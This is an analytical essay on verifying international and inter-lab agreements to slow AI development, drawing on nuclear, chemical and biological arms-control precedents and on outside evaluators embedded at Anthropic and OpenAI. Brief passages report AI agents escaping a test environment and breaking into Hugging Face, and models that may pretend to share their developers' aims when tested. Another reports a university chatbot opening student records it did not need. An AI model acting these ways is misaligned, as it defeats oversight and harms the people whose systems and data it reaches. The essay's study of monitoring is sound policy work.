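Negotiators on AI could make the same kind of bargain by limiting very large training runs, which are hard to hide, and leaving out research into better training methods. They might reach agreement sooner that way. But labs could then shift their effort into whatever was left out, as nuclear testing moved underground.

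### Why inspection can be dangerous

Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position." Coe and Vaynman think this sort of fear is the main reason arms control is so rare. In their theory, monitoring has to show enough for the other side to trust that a state is complying, but not so much that the other side gains a large advantage in a later conflict. Sometimes no level of monitoring meets both conditions, and then the states can't reach a deal, even if both would be better off with one.

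Their mathematical model makes the first requirement precise. A state that cheats has a chance λ of completing its new weapon in each period, and its rival has a chance τ of noticing an attempt that has not yet succeeded. Cheating costs k. A finished weapon is worth G more to the state than being caught would be, and R is the most that the rival can offer as a reward for compliance. If we ignore the discounting of future gains, the state will comply when

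(λ + τ(1 − λ))R ≥ λG − k.

The left side is the reward multiplied by the chance of losing it. The right side is the expected gain from cheating, minus its cost. With invented values of 10 per cent for λ, 20 for R, 50 for G and 1 for k, the rival needs to notice only about 11 per cent of attempts. If the weapon is worth 200 instead of 50, the rival needs to notice about 94 per cent. Spies and satellites might be enough to detect 11 per cent, but detecting 94 per cent would probably require access to the other side's facilities. Recursive self-improvement would have the same effect on an agreement between labs, because it would increase the gain from cheating and so require detection to be closer to certain.

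Iraq illustrates the second requirement. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, yet it kept obstructing inspectors. Coe and Vaynman point out that the office that hid the weapons programmes also ran Saddam Hussein's personal security, and that his palaces were large enough to conceal weapons work. Inspections thorough enough to rule out weapons would also have revealed how to reach him, while the United States was trying to have him overthrown. American officials took his refusals as a sign of guilt. A lab that refuses to show a rival its training records might be hiding a breach, or might only be protecting its methods.

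Better design can ease the problem. In the talks that led to the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, the United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then decided that it could not accept them at its own sites. It later devised a missile-factory sensor that could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of the permitted ones. The Soviet leadership concluded that inspections would embarrass its armed forces more than endanger them. In a 2026 book, Vaynman adds that domestic political upheaval, such as a change of leader, can also make rivals more willing to accept monitoring.

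Labs face a different version of the trade-off. Much of the evidence that a lab had complied would be in records that also show how it trained its model, and a rival that saw them could copy the method. But a lab whose secrets leaked would lose money and perhaps its lead, whereas Saddam feared for his life. Labs can also sue over stolen secrets.

Coe and Vaynman suggest using a third party that reports only whether each side has complied. This should be easier for companies, which already let outside auditors see their accounts, than it was for Iraq, where the CIA had infiltrated the inspection teams. It is less clear whether a lab would let outsiders work inside its offices than whether it would hand over data.

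Daley applies the trade-off to his example of a deal between the United States and China, in which each side would declare in advance every training run above a set amount of computing. To confirm that a run stayed within its limit, a monitor might ask how many chips it used, how they were connected and how much data passed between them. The answers could also reveal how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power and how its best lab organises its work. Even brief reports leak information, since their timing could show how often a lab runs experiments. Anyone who combined them with satellite images and job advertisements might work out when the lab's next model was due.

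Daley's main worry is that these problems make one another worse. A party that fears leaks shares less data. Its rival then becomes less sure of compliance and asks for more, which makes the first party more afraid. Better analysis tools can strengthen this cycle, because a party has to consider what its rival might learn from stored data years later.

Daley proposes a remedy he calls filterability, in which the monitoring system would separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected party could check exactly what the monitor had collected and kept. He admits that nobody knows whether this would work against a hostile government. Filterability should be easier to achieve against a rival lab, which has no intelligence service, though any store of several labs' secrets would attract governments too.

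### Counting chips and checking logs

An inspector at a nuclear plant can measure how highly its uranium is enriched, and a high level suggests it is meant for a weapon. *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) points out that AI chips provide no similar evidence, because "computations do not leave physical traces." A monitor therefore has to know where the chips are and get a record of their computations as they run.

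Proposals for observing AI development usually begin with declarations, in which each lab, and each cloud company that rents computers to labs, lists its data centres and the chips in them. Baker notes that nearly all states have disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy plants, and that the superpowers even told each other where they kept nuclear weapons, so it should be reasonable to ask for a list of data centres.

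Very few companies can make the most advanced AI chips, so the monitor can then check the declarations against those companies' sales records. If a manufacturer sold a lab 120,000 chips and the lab declares 100,000, the monitor can ask about the other 20,000. Chips that changed hands before the records began would be harder to trace.

Next, each data centre logs what its chips do, including how many work together on one job and for how long. To stop a lab from rewriting its logs later, the monitor can require a cryptographic commitment. The lab computes a short code from each log and from saved copies of the partly trained model, and sends only the code. The code does not reveal the files' contents, but it will no longer match if the lab changes them.

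Finally, the monitor tests a sample. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a secure data centre that both sides oversee. The lab brings in the original files for the pieces of work the monitor chose, and the fingerprints prove that they are the right ones. Software that both sides have inspected then checks the files against the rules, and only the result leaves the building. This keeps the lab's training method private, as well as the monitor's tests, so the lab cannot prepare for them.

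The sample can be small. If 300 randomly chosen pieces of logged work all pass, the monitor can be 95 per cent confident that less than 1 per cent of the work breaks the rules. In a data centre with 100,000 chips, 1 per cent of the work equals the output of 1,000 chips. Those chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would need about eight years to carry out 10²⁶ operations. So a few hundred checks could rule out a very large training run hidden in the logs, provided that each check can recognise forbidden work. The checks do not cover chips that the lab never declared.

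Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse would go further and build the rules into the hardware. Ammann helped design "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", in which a secure processor monitors the data going to and from an AI chip and blocks forbidden work, such as a training run over the limit. The chip would disable itself if anyone tampered with it, and an agreed group of parties could update the rules. This would prevent breaches instead of reporting them afterwards. But labs may object to running their businesses on chips that outsiders could restrict even more than they object to sharing logs.

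### What has been built so far

Baker's 2023 study looked at nuclear verification for clues to whether AI development could be monitored. It compared the systems used to stop nuclear weapons spreading, to limit American and Russian forces, and to detect nuclear tests. The strongest system of each kind had no known major failure and detected the few known attempts at serious violations. Under earlier systems, inspectors who concentrated on declared nuclear sites repeatedly missed secret ones, and Iraq came close to building a bomb despite inspections.

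This record is encouraging but limited. There were few attempts to detect, and the record would not include a violation that nobody detected.

Baker concluded that, if governments prepared, verifying AI chips could be made no harder than verification they had handled before. They would need secure, affordable ways to inspect chips without exposing private data, and a modest system set up early that they could expand quickly once they had the political will. All the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones. Baker also warned that governments would probably accept less costly verification for AI than for nuclear weapons, because they gave AI security a lower priority.

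Some of that preparation has since happened. Ammann and her collaborators published their chip design in April 2025, though only as a proposal. The Chip Security Act, then before the US Congress, would have required advanced American chips to confirm their location, which would help count the chips but not determine what they were computing. Zero-knowledge proofs, which let a lab prove a statement about its model without revealing anything else, still required too much computation for most AI work.

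Harack reports more practical progress in a demonstration that OpenMined, a non-profit, ran with the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic. The participants inspected code together and then ran it on private data from several organisations without revealing the data to one another. The test used confidential computing, a hardware feature that keeps data hidden while a chip works on it. Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips already have this feature. Harack thinks labs and government institutes could use this approach at scale today.

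That claim is convincing for cooperative checks, such as letting an auditor test a model without seeing how the lab built it. But the participants in the demonstration all wanted it to work, and none was trying to hide a training run. An agreement to slow down would have to deal with participants who were. Harack also warns against relying on confidential computing to withstand a determined attack by the United States or China. The more secure version, with the jointly overseen data centre, would need a few more years of research and engineering. Daley mentions recent work that measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but he too thinks it is far from a complete system.

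### A limit that stays still while methods improve

Even perfect logs measure only computing, and the computing needed for a given capability keeps falling. Suppose labs agree not to train any model with more than 10²⁶ operations. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a site with 100,000 chips performs 4 × 10¹⁹ a second and reaches the limit in about 29 days. A site with 10,000 chips needs about 290 days.

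Suppose that better methods cut the computing needed for a given capability by two-thirds every year.

| Years after the agreement | Operations needed for the same capability | Time on 100,000 chips | Time on 10,000 chips | Chips needed to finish in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 29 days | 290 days | 7,900 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 10 days | 96 days | 2,600 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3 days | 32 days | 880 |
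| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 1 day | 11 days | 290 |

After one year, a lab could use a third of its allowance to train the model that the limit was meant to prevent, and its logs would accurately show no breach. With its full allowance, it could train a model that would have needed 3 × 10²⁶ operations, or three times the limit, when the agreement began. After three years, it could train one that would have needed 27 times the limit.

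Mistakes in the count also become more serious over time, as the last column shows. If a monitor overlooks 2,500 chips when the agreement starts, a cheat would need more than three years to reach the forbidden capability with them. Three years into the agreement, the same 2,500 chips could do it in about six weeks. Lamberth and Scharre argue that controls on chips can work even if they leak, because a violator has to gather a very large number. That argument is good when the agreement starts but weakens every year.

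The tripling is an assumption. Lamberth and Scharre cite a measurement from image recognition, where the computing needed for the same performance halved every nine months between 2012 and 2021, an improvement of about two and a half times a year. At that rate, a lab would need about 6 per cent of the original computing after three years, compared with about 4 per cent in the table, so the limit would weaken almost as fast.

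Baker recommends lowering the limit as methods improve. Someone would have to estimate how fast they are improving, and the labs, which know most about this, keep their best methods secret. A lower limit would also make monitoring a much larger job. It is practical to watch a handful of companies with 100,000 chips each, but everyone with 290 would include many universities and ordinary businesses that have no part in the race. Limiting the total number of chips might slow the improvement itself, since researchers need chips to test new methods, though nobody can say by how much.

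### What else a chip count misses

A lab could also divide its work among several sites. Ten data centres with 10,000 chips each could carry out 10²⁶ operations in 29 days, with each logging only a tenth of the total. Daley treats this as an accounting problem, separate from that of finding a secret site. If the lab has declared all ten, a monitor can add up their logs and look for heavy data traffic between them. Adding up the logs is harder if the sites belong to different companies or lie in different countries, because no single owner or government would have all the records.

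Research done by AI systems is harder to measure. When a lab's model writes code or plans an experiment, the lab is running a model it has already trained, which the industry calls inference. In a log, this can look much like serving customers. The research may lead to better training methods, and so to more capability from the same chips. Daley adds that a model can gain new abilities without a new training run by using more computing on each answer.

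Lamberth and Scharre argued in 2023 that training was the best stage to control, because it took far more computing power than using the finished model. Their reasoning still applies to someone who copies a model and runs it with little computing power, but it applies less well to a lab that uses thousands of chips to run AI models as researchers. The signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" were most worried about this kind of automated research, so a limit on training runs would address their main concern only indirectly.

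An agreement could limit the computing a lab uses for its own research as well as for training runs. Monitors would then have to use logs to separate the lab's own requests from its customers', and a lab could cheat by posing as a customer. Daley's more modest argument for monitoring training is that a large run is visible enough to give warning before the model is finished. He expects monitors to change what they measure as the technology changes.

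The oldest difficulty is dual use, meaning that the same technology has civilian and dangerous purposes. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the dilemma for governments, which want to limit costly military competition without losing valuable civilian uses. Daley borrows their example of a fermenter, which can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, so an inspector learns little from finding one.

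An inspector can at least test what is in a fermenter. The same AI model may help one user design a vaccine and another make a pathogen, and its training log won't show how it will be used because users decide that later. Developers can also retrain a finished model for a new task at little cost. Lamberth and Scharre add that if only software separates a permitted system from a banned one, the owner can change it as soon as the inspectors leave.

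Dodge and Hochberg, writing for the National Institute for Public Policy, argue that AI is too general to count and cap. They add that the real competition is over computing power, chip factories, talent and energy, and that arms control was never designed for that. But computing power and chip factories are among the easiest parts of the AI industry to observe. So their objection, though strong against an agreement about how people may use AI, is weaker against one that limits how much computing goes into training it.

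One way to deal with dual use is to limit whatever inspectors can see and accept that the limit will also cover harmless things, as the missile treaties did. Coe and Vaynman mention that, between the world wars, the great powers could have taken the more drastic step of banning the manufacture of all motor vehicles, civilian and military. Spies could probably have verified the ban without inspections, but the powers would have had to give up cars and lorries to get rid of tanks.

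A limit on every large training run, whatever the model is for, would work in the same way. The monitor would not have to judge anyone's intentions, but the agreement would also block models that could have helped doctors or engineers. A government might accept that loss in exchange for safety, as it does with other regulations. A lab would be giving up its next product, so it would want to be much surer that its rivals were giving up theirs.

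## Can inspectors work inside a private company?

Chemical companies have had to admit international inspectors since 1997, when the Chemical Weapons Convention came into force. A treaty that covered only armies would have missed most of the relevant equipment, because many ingredients of chemical weapons have ordinary uses. Thiodiglycol goes into inks and dyes, but it can also be used to make mustard gas. Phosgene killed thousands of soldiers in the First World War, and manufacturers now use it to make plastics.

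The convention sorts the most worrying chemicals into three schedules, according to how dangerous they are and how much industry needs them. A company that handles listed chemicals above set quantities declares its plants and output to its government every year. Large producers of many unlisted organic chemicals do the same, because someone could convert their equipment to make chemical weapons. The governments pass the declarations to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, which chooses plants to visit. Inspectors give two days' notice before visiting a plant that handles a Schedule 2 chemical such as thiodiglycol, and they may stay for four days. Most other commercial plants get five days' notice and a one-day visit. The inspectors tour the site, compare its records with the declaration and sometimes take samples.

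About 100 inspectors do this work, according to *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, an analysis of past treaties by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari for the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University. In 2019, before the pandemic disrupted travel, the OPCW made 241 industrial inspections, and roughly 5,000 sites were open to inspection. At that rate, each site would be inspected about once every 20 years on average, though riskier plants are inspected more often.

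The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, watches the civil nuclear industry much more closely. Andersson Sundén and colleagues count about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, or over two per facility. Inspectors measure nuclear material, check it against the operator's accounts, and leave seals and cameras to record what happens between visits. After they missed Iraq's secret programme, the agency drew up an additional protocol that gives them wider access in countries that accept it, including to places with no declared nuclear material. AI labs would need a routine closer to the IAEA's than the OPCW's, since a large training run can start and finish within a month.

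### How the chemical industry came to accept inspectors

The OPCW has no direct power over companies. Each member state sets up a national authority, an office that collects declarations, escorts inspectors and answers to the OPCW for what the state's companies do. Each state must also pass laws that make companies cooperate. In the United States, officials can get a search warrant if a plant's owner refuses to let inspectors in.

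Sofi (2026) complains in *The World Has Arms Control Regimes* that the OPCW, despite its 193 member states, cannot make an AI company hand over its model tests, even when those tests concern chemical weapons. That is true, but without national laws the OPCW could not make a chemical company do anything either. The AI industry lacks a treaty and a government that answers for its labs. A new international organisation would not help much until both existed.

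The convention provides for managed access, which means inspection under agreed limits that protect company secrets unrelated to the commitment. A host can put away papers, cover equipment, log off computers and restrict chemical analysis to checking whether listed substances are present. If these precautions leave doubts, the host must make a reasonable effort to settle them by other means.

Manufacturers helped to design these rules. The main American trade association, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association, advised negotiators during the 1980s, took part in trial inspections and lobbied the Senate to ratify the treaty in 1997. It had commercial reasons to do so, because the treaty restricts trade in listed chemicals with countries that have not joined, and American exporters stood to lose sales if the United States stayed out. Very few of these companies wanted to sell chemical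 weapons, so the treaty required them to accept paperwork and visits but not to give up a product. AI labs would be admitting inspectors to police limits on the product they sell, and they have no similar reason to volunteer unless governments or customers make inspection a condition of doing business.

The convention also lets any member demand a "challenge inspection" anywhere on another member's territory, including at an undeclared plant. The accused government cannot refuse. No member has made such a demand in nearly 30 years. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that challenge inspections go unused when a great power backs the suspected violator. They propose that unusual computing activity should automatically trigger an inspection of an AI site, so that no government has to make the accusation.

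Labs might accuse each other too readily. Governments hesitate to do so because they have diplomatic relations to protect, but a lab could gain from an accusation that ties up its rival's engineers for a week. The OPCW's executive council can block a frivolous demand for an inspection with a three-quarters vote. It has never needed to, but labs would probably need a similar rule.

### Hercules and the biological weapons protocol

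Hercules, a private American company, hosted Soviet inspectors at its plant in Utah under the INF Treaty of 1987. The company had made rocket motors for the Pershing II missile, which the treaty banned. In Russia, thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk. Andersson Sundén and colleagues recount that for thirteen years the Americans watched every truck that left the gate, to make sure that none carried the banned SS-20 missile.

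Each government picked its own inspectors, and the other could object to individuals. Inspectors could patrol the perimeter and examine vehicles large enough to hold a missile, but they had no general right to enter the factory, so Hercules could keep its manufacturing methods secret. Hercules could also hardly refuse the inspections, because it was a military contractor and the government that bought its rocket motors had signed the treaty.

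A missile has to pass through the factory gate before it is useful, but a lab can use a new model in its own research without releasing it to anyone. An inspector who saw only what the lab shipped to customers would miss its automated research. Inspectors would have to go inside the lab, which Hercules never had to allow at its factory.

Biological arms control is a discouraging precedent for inspecting private companies. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned the weapons but created no inspectorate. From 1995, negotiators in Geneva worked on a protocol that would have required certain laboratories and factories to declare their activities and accept random visits, as well as investigations of suspected breaches. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. American officials argued that the protocol would not catch a determined cheat and would put biodefence secrets and confidential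 business information at risk. American drug companies had also opposed routine visits. The talks collapsed, and the convention still has no inspectorate.

The biology explains why the same inspections can be called both too weak and too intrusive. A visit proves little because a cheat can sterilise the tank beforehand, and a small sample of a microbe can grow into a large stock within days. A visit can also reveal a drug company's most valuable secret, which may be the microbe itself or the way the company grows it.

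Labs resemble drug companies more than chemical companies, because their training records would reveal their methods. But the protocol's failure doesn't prove that trade secrets were the decisive obstacle. A government worried about its own biodefence research might have rejected the protocol even if every drug company had supported it.

### Inspectors arrive at the labs

Some labs have begun to admit outsiders without a treaty. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, examined OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 before their release in 2023. A 2024 blog post, *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, reported that METR seemed to have had no special access since. By early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were giving METR access to their most capable internal models, according to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

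Pressure for closer access grew in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents (AI models that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. August (2026) points out in *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI* that OpenAI's internal teams had seen warning signs for weeks before anyone outside the company knew.

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that every frontier lab give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and committed Anthropic to doing so whatever its rivals did. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trained its models. Amodei calls this access the key step in making any promise to slow down verifiable. Ough (2026) adds in *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?* that the evaluators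 would have desks and badges, and could publish their main findings without Anthropic's editorial control. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match the commitment.

The details proved harder to agree on. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that both companies sought significant control in negotiations over what evaluators could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic later became more flexible. On 15 October it announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk staff. A month later, OpenAI named its first four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which study the behaviour or inner workings of AI models.

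*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) makes a more ambitious proposal, called Whole-Lab Inspection, in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside leading labs in each other's countries. They could question staff and inspect anything in the labs, including hardware, messages, code and computing logs, but they could not make changes.

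| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Whole-Lab Inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who chooses the inspectors** | Anthropic chose METR | OpenAI chose Transluce and approves each person | The American and Chinese governments |
| **What they see** | Most of what Anthropic's own risk staff see | A handful of models, selected safety tests and past transcripts | Staff, buildings, messages, code and computing logs |
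| **What they may publish** | Findings on risks, incidents and practices, with narrow redactions | Findings on released models only, with redactions | No rule proposed |
| **Who can end the access** | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also decides on any extension beyond six weeks | Either government |

The last row matters most for arms control. Anthropic and OpenAI both admit evaluators voluntarily, and no law requires them to continue. Expelling METR would damage Anthropic's reputation, and rivals would notice, so even a threat to expel it would give them some warning. But a lab that had decided to break an agreement might be willing to accept a week of bad press.

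### What the evaluators can see and publish

Anthropic withholds customer data, confidential legal advice and the internal design of its models from METR. The company cannot veto METR's findings, but it can redact information in narrow, predefined categories. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) quotes the company as saying that METR may state publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what was removed.

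These terms apply only to METR. Anthropic has three tiers of evaluators, and METR is the only one in the top tier. SecureBio, a non-profit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. It is in the lowest tier and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

METR's earlier work suggests that it will publish unwelcome findings. In May 2026 it reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report and concluded that the evidence did not adequately support the company's conclusion (METR, 2026). For that review, METR read a draft of an internal review and five passages missing from the public version of the report, and received answers to more than two dozen questions, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR now has its own access to internal systems, so it depends less on asking the right questions.

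OpenAI's terms are stricter. In Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the evaluators write that their access is "not comparable" to an employee's. They can study at least one unreleased model but cannot publish results about it. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive their full findings. The evaluators can ask for more access and will report which requests OpenAI refuses.

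A team of six from Apollo Research has four months inside OpenAI, and Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the team's limited access. OpenAI can't remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes a condition that would matter greatly to an arms inspector. If an engineer tells Apollo that OpenAI skipped a safety test, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo verifies it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal.

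OpenAI has not yet given outsiders the access that Altman pledged. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that this kind of work has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say over much of the investigation. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, so its claims need checking, but the terms that Transluce and Apollo published support this one.

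The labs' evaluators have more freedom to publish their findings than treaty inspectors do. OPCW inspectors report through their organisation, which keeps the details of plants confidential, and they cannot publish what they find on their own initiative. METR can say publicly that Anthropic has fallen short, and Anthropic's competitors can read it. An agreement to slow down would depend on that right, because each lab would need to hear about a rival's breach from someone other than the rival.

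### Would inspectors give away a lab's secrets?

Anthropic withholds its architecture partly because evaluators may also work for other companies, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. It has also separated the six METR employees from the rest of METR. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see what the six are doing.

These precautions make it harder to compare companies. METR works inside both OpenAI and Anthropic, so it could in principle tell each whether the other was keeping an agreement. It could judge this more consistently if one team saw both labs, but that team would also be the easiest way for one lab's secrets to reach the other. To reduce this risk, METR uses controls, described in *How we protect confidential information* (2026), that limit each researcher to records from the models they are allowed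 to use. Even so, METR's *Updates* lists two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a digital key to publicly available models. METR believes that the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

One shared inspectorate still looks better than having labs inspect each other. Five labs would need 20 inspection arrangements if each inspected the other four, and every visiting engineer would work for a competitor. Governments have faced a similar choice. In a database of 33 treaties signed between 1959 and 2015, Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that 95 per cent of the inspection arrangements in two-party treaties relied on the parties inspecting each other. Treaties with many parties used an international organisation's inspectors about ten times as often as two-party treaties did. The researchers recommend a new body for AI, organised like the OPCW.

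Choussat and Khoja argue that trade secrets already leak from the labs, because employees change jobs and publish research, and spies can bribe staff or break into computers. They conclude that Chinese inspectors in an American lab would learn little that China could not obtain anyway. Coe and Vaynman describe a bargain in which monitoring must prove compliance without giving away an important advantage, and Choussat and Khoja abandon the second condition.

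The argument is weaker than Choussat and Khoja suggest. Spies steal fragments and can't be sure what they have missed, while an inspector with access to every message and code repository could look up the answer. If secrets flowed as freely as they say, the leading labs would struggle to stay ahead. Open access would also transfer knowledge mainly from the leader to the followers, which gives the leader another reason not to sign.

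A pause would make leaked methods less useful while it lasted, because nobody could train a new model with them. But the methods could be used once the pause ended, and a government planning to break out of the agreement would have collected its rival's best ideas beforehand. Companies have more to fear from leaks than governments do, because they would bear most of the loss. Choussat and Khoja's plan would therefore need a national law that compels labs to take part, just as the chemical treaty needed national laws to compel manufacturers.

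### Can an inspector recognise a dangerous capability?

A chemist with the right instruments can tell whether a sample contains sarin. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that an AI inspector would instead have to judge whether a capability is dangerous, a kind of judgement that some earlier inspection procedures never required.

That contrast is a little too sharp. Sarin has no civilian use, but thiodiglycol is used to make ink as well as mustard gas, and the OPCW manages to inspect plants that use it. The convention bans any toxic chemical intended for a weapon, so besides running a yes-or-no chemical test, inspectors check whether a plant's quantities, equipment and customers fit its stated purpose. If a plant bought 50 tonnes of thiodiglycol and its ink accounts for only 30, they can ask about the rest.

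Capabilities are still much harder to judge. When METR reviewed Anthropic's risk report in May, much of the disagreement was about a survey on how people used the model. METR thought the survey was weak evidence about the level of risk because of its small sample and the way its questions were framed. The two organisations drew different conclusions even though both had relevant expertise and METR had seen confidential material. If Anthropic had been accused of breaking an agreement, its rivals would probably have believed METR and its supporters would have believed Anthropic.

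Unlike a chemical sample, an AI model can also behave differently when it is being tested. Anthropic therefore asks that its evaluators be able to recognise when a test has failed, for example because a model is only pretending to share its developers' aims.

Inspectors can avoid some of these judgements if the agreement limits activities instead of capabilities. Choussat and Khoja suggest that inspectors start with the computing jobs that use the most chips and check whether any of them is forbidden research. The agreement could also limit how long AI agents work without supervision and how much computing a lab uses to run its own models. Inspectors who disagree about whether a model is dangerous could still agree that it had worked unsupervised for 40 hours when the limit was 24.

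The same proposal would still require the judgements that METR and Anthropic found difficult. Inspectors would measure how much a model improves during post-training, the stage at which developers refine an already trained model, and block models that improve too much. The rules would also go out of date quickly. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that the chemical treaty's procedures from 1997 largely still work, whereas AI capabilities change on a cycle of 6 to 24 months.

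Inspectors can also read only what someone has recorded. August, an AI auditor, describes a university whose chatbot had begun opening students' personal records it didn't need. The engineers fixed the fault but kept no official record of it, because no rule required one. Choussat and Khoja are probably right that labs log more than most organisations, since labs track computing use and many record employees' screens. An agreement would still have to specify which records a lab must keep, or a careful cheat would leave gaps that looked like ordinary poor record-keeping.

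### Six people and too much to read

Jacob Krell, of the security company Suzu Labs, argues that "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" (*Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Global Security Mag). He says they would receive as much material as employees do and would spend most of their time keeping up with it.

Small teams can find faults. METR's list of its work includes two exercises in 2026, at Anthropic and OpenAI, in which one or two people spent three weeks attacking a lab's system for monitoring its AI agents and found new weaknesses. One weakness is enough to show that a safeguard is flawed, but an arms inspector has to show that nobody has broken the rules anywhere. Labs that are holding back would need inspectors to do the second task, and Krell's objection is much stronger against it.

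Choussat and Khoja would have AI agents search the records and pass suspicious items to human inspectors. Investigators tried something similar after the attack on Hugging Face. Two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit had six days on site at OpenAI, and they left much of the analysis to AI agents because there was so much material. Mother Jones quotes one of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, who found that the agents' work was "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand." Better models may improve on this, but an inspectorate would still have to decide whether to trust a model made by one of the companies it inspects.

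More inspectors would help, but they would be expensive. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of OPCW and IAEA inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, and the pay of senior engineers in frontier AI at $500,000 to $3 million. A chemical weapons inspector has few better-paid alternatives, whereas an AI inspector could apply for a job at the lab being inspected. The OPCW already loses experienced inspectors because it limits their service to seven years.

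An inspectorate of 100 people, the size of the OPCW's, would cost between $50 million and $300 million a year if it matched those engineers' salaries, which is small by the industry's standards. METR alone raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026, and Anthropic's share listing raised more than a thousand times that amount. But public organisations rarely pay as much as AI companies do, and governments might not want to start. Some people would accept less because they believe in the work, as METR's staff presumably do, but relying on that to staff a permanent inspectorate would be risky.

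### Who the inspectors depend on

An inspector who hopes to work for a lab has a reason not to offend it. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* include disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. Cooling-off periods weaken this incentive but also make the job less attractive, which adds to the problem of pay.

METR and Transluce have removed the most obvious conflict of interest by refusing payment. METR's *Featured Research* acknowledges that METR still accepts access to models and free use of them. A less visible dependence remains, because an organisation whose work requires access to unreleased models needs the labs to keep inviting it, and Anthropic and OpenAI can each choose someone else next time.

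Goodfire's position is more awkward because the main audience for its work is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks it looks like contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Its work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but a rival lab would be unwise to treat Goodfire as an inspector.

Bank supervision handles these conflicts differently. Amodei mentions it as a precedent, and Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside the largest banks, though it concedes that the parallel is imperfect. In the United States, national banks pay fees that fund their regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, but they cannot choose their examiners, dismiss them or decide which records they may read. The law gives those powers to the regulator, which can also fine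 a bank or order it to stop a practice. METR takes no money from Anthropic, but it has none of these powers, and neither does the external auditor promised in the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that six companies signed in September 2026.

The comparison with bank examiners also shows a drawback of secrecy. Banks accept examiners partly because they keep their findings confidential, which prevents a poor report from starting a panic. An evaluator who could compel a lab to open its files but could tell only the government might serve the public well and still be of little use to a rival deciding whether to keep its side of an agreement. Governments would have to pass a law giving AI inspectors both the examiner's right of entry and METR's right to report a breach.

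Even examiners with legal powers and plenty of staff can miss problems or fail to get them fixed. The Office of the Comptroller had about 65 examiners at JPMorgan Chase in 2012, when traders in the bank's London office lost around $6 billion on bets that the examiners had not understood in time. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 with 31 supervisory warnings still unresolved. Its supervisors had seen many of the problems and had the authority to act, but had not made the bank fix them.

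## Do promises of restraint between labs hold?

On 25 November 1969 Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and limit its research to defence. He asked the Soviet Union for nothing in return. A promise that a party makes regardless of what its rivals do is called unilateral restraint. Nixon's advisers thought that germ weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal, so the country lost little by giving them up. The Army had destroyed the stocks by 1973, and the policy still stands.

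The Soviet Union appeared to reciprocate the American promise to give up biological weapons by signing the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. Soon afterwards its leaders expanded a secret weapons programme that eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Moscow blamed bad meat and did not admit the military cause until 1992. The United States kept its promise despite the Soviet deception because it had little use for the weapons.

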